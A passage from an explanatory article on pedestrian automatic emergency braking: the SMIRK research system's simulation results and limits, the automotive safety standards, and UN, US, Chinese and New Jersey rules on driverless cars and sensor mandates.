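
The team also tested the complete system in simulated drives. Varying conditions such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point gave 2,430 possible combinations, from which they chose 25. Every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurs in at least one of these drives, but most combinations of three or more do not. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23.

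The two collisions counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking. In one, the pedestrian started 15 m from the car, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s when it hit her. Such a small drop is odd, since half a second of hard braking would have cut the speed by about 4 m/s, and the paper does not explain it.

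SMIRK never braked for a plain shape in 13 drives, or in 13 more with slightly altered conditions. That is encouraging, but if SMIRK braked falsely in one such encounter out of 20, it would have about a 26 percent chance of making no mistakes in all 26 drives.

In the simulated scenery, almost nothing varied except the clouds. A real country road has signposts, bushes, animals and shadows, any of which could cause a false detection, and the results don't show how often they would. The simulated radar was even simpler, with one signature for all people and another for all shapes. SMIRK processes the camera image only after the radar detects an object, so if a real radar discarded a stationary pedestrian's echo, the car would not brake, however good the camera was.

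The team also did not show that SMIRK can detect when it has left its design domain. An early version of the autoencoder processed the whole image and seemed promising for recognising nightfall or heavy fog. But it could not distinguish simple shapes from so much background, so the team limited it to the area around the detected pedestrian.

The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks. A pedestrian projected onto the road would probably not make SMIRK brake, because the projection would return no radar echo. Hiding a real pedestrian would be easier, because an attacker would only have to fool the camera. The team left tests of such attacks to later research.

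Borg and colleagues conclude that they have presented enough evidence that the learned component is safe in its domain, but they state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who contributed what. Such worry about a system that cannot hurt anyone helps explain why carmakers do not publish safety cases for the cars they sell.

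### Five standards and the gap between them

A carmaker developing a real pedestrian-braking system can draw on several industry standards, each of which deals with a different question.

| Standard | Question | Example of a problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if something malfunctions? | The camera's cable comes loose |
| ISO 21448 | Is the system safe when nothing malfunctions? | The network misses a crouching child |
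| ISO/PAS 8800 | How should a carmaker develop and justify AI in a vehicle? | The training images include no road workers |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | How could someone attack the vehicle's electronics? | An intruder installs altered software |
| UL 4600 | Is the safety case for an autonomous vehicle complete and convincing? | The argument leaves out driving at night |

A car can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be dangerous because its perception is poor. ISO 21448 addresses this problem by having engineers list the situations known to cause dangerous behaviour and test whether the system handles them. They then look for unlisted dangerous situations and estimate how likely the car is to meet one they have not found. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design and repeat the process. In SMIRK's case, the construction worker would be a newly discovered situation, and the team could respond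 by adding road workers to the training images.

ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but Borg and colleagues note that it explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. These fit better under ISO/SAE 21434, which has the carmaker identify threats, judge the risk of each and decide how to respond. A carmaker could include altered signs or projected images in that analysis, but the standard does not prescribe a list of attacks to test. The same is broadly true of ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, although an assessor could reasonably ask about such attacks under either. None of the five standards appears to require a fixed test with stickers, projections or false radar signals.

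An altered sign can therefore easily end up with no team responsible for it. The safety engineers can treat it as an attack and leave it to the security engineers, who may be more concerned with people breaking into the car's computers, which putting a sticker on a sign doesn't require.

### What the law requires

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Binding rules for driverless cars are much newer. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185. It applies in countries that adopt it under a 1958 agreement, which the United States has not joined. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical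 Regulation, which countries outside that agreement can turn into national law.

Both rely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after sale. Manufacturers can choose their sensors but must justify the result. How strict the rules are in practice will depend on the officials who read the safety cases, and on whether they would notice that a 1 percent requirement had become 3 percent. The rules cover systems that do all the driving, so they do not apply to supervised systems such as Tesla's consumer FSD.

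The American rule for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, takes the opposite approach by setting specific tests. NHTSA adopted it in 2024 to require automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on new light vehicles. It doesn't specify which sensors to use. Systems have to work at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). Stopping from 90 mph takes about 100 m even with hard braking, so the system has to detect a stopped car from at least that far away.

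The rule is not yet in force. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how lawsuits and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when it would apply and in what form. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 model-year cars still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, and found it confusing that the government was also speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

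China has made several standards compulsory. The standard for supervised driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, and 70 percent of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 have such systems, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the standard covers three types of system, from steering within a single lane to following a navigation route, and sets rules for data recording, interaction with the driver and user training. Caixin's outline mentions no compulsory sensors. A standard for emergency braking follows in January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*.

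A separate Chinese standard covers more highly automated cars, which do not need constant supervision. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). In June 2026 a rumour spread that it would require radar on some of these cars and lidar on others. Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) found no mention of either in the draft. The draft required the system to detect objects up to 9 m to each side and at a distance ahead that increases with speed, and to compensate when conditions such as weather impair its perception. The redundancy it required was for steering, braking, power and control.

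### Whether the law should name the sensors

New Jersey may instead require driverless cars to have cameras and two other kinds of sensing system, in practice radar and lidar, under a bill that was still before the state legislature in July 2026. *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* (Popa, 2026) reports that this would be the first such law in any US state and would keep Tesla's robotaxis out unless the company changed their hardware. A nearly identical bill is pending in New York.

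In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla asks its supporters to oppose the bill and argues that lawmakers should prioritize "real safety outcomes and performance". There is a good case for this, because a sensor rule can require a carmaker to install a radar but cannot easily require the software to use it well. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had cameras, radar and lidar, and some networks that combine camera and radar data work almost as well without the radar. A law that names today's sensors could also exclude a better future camera system, or make carmakers pay for parts that new technology has made unnecessary.

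A performance rule depends on someone measuring the performance. Deaths are too rare to measure before a car goes on sale, so the regulator has to rely on a limited set of tests and on data from the manufacturer. A carmaker that knows the tests can tune its software to pass them. SMIRK's averages looked excellent on test data its makers had designed, even though the software often rejected one pedestrian. Tesla's argument would be more convincing if the company published its data on perception errors instead of asking NHTSA to keep so much of its evidence confidential.

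An inspector can check compliance with a sensor rule in minutes, without trusting anyone's data. A second kind of sensor may also help in situations that nobody thought to test, because it depends on different physics. These advantages are greatest for driverless cars, where no human can make up for a missed detection and regulators have the least experience judging safety cases.

Regulators could get much of the protection of a mandatory second sensor by testing cars in the conditions where that sensor should matter most. They could require a car to stop for a dummy in artificial fog, in darkness and against a low sun, and change the dummy's clothing and position each time so that carmakers cannot prepare for one particular test. A car with only cameras might pass by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. The tests would also have to include shadows, bridges and plastic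 bags, because otherwise a car could pass by braking for everything. They would still not cover dangers that nobody had thought of, which is the best remaining argument for requiring a second sensor in driverless cars.
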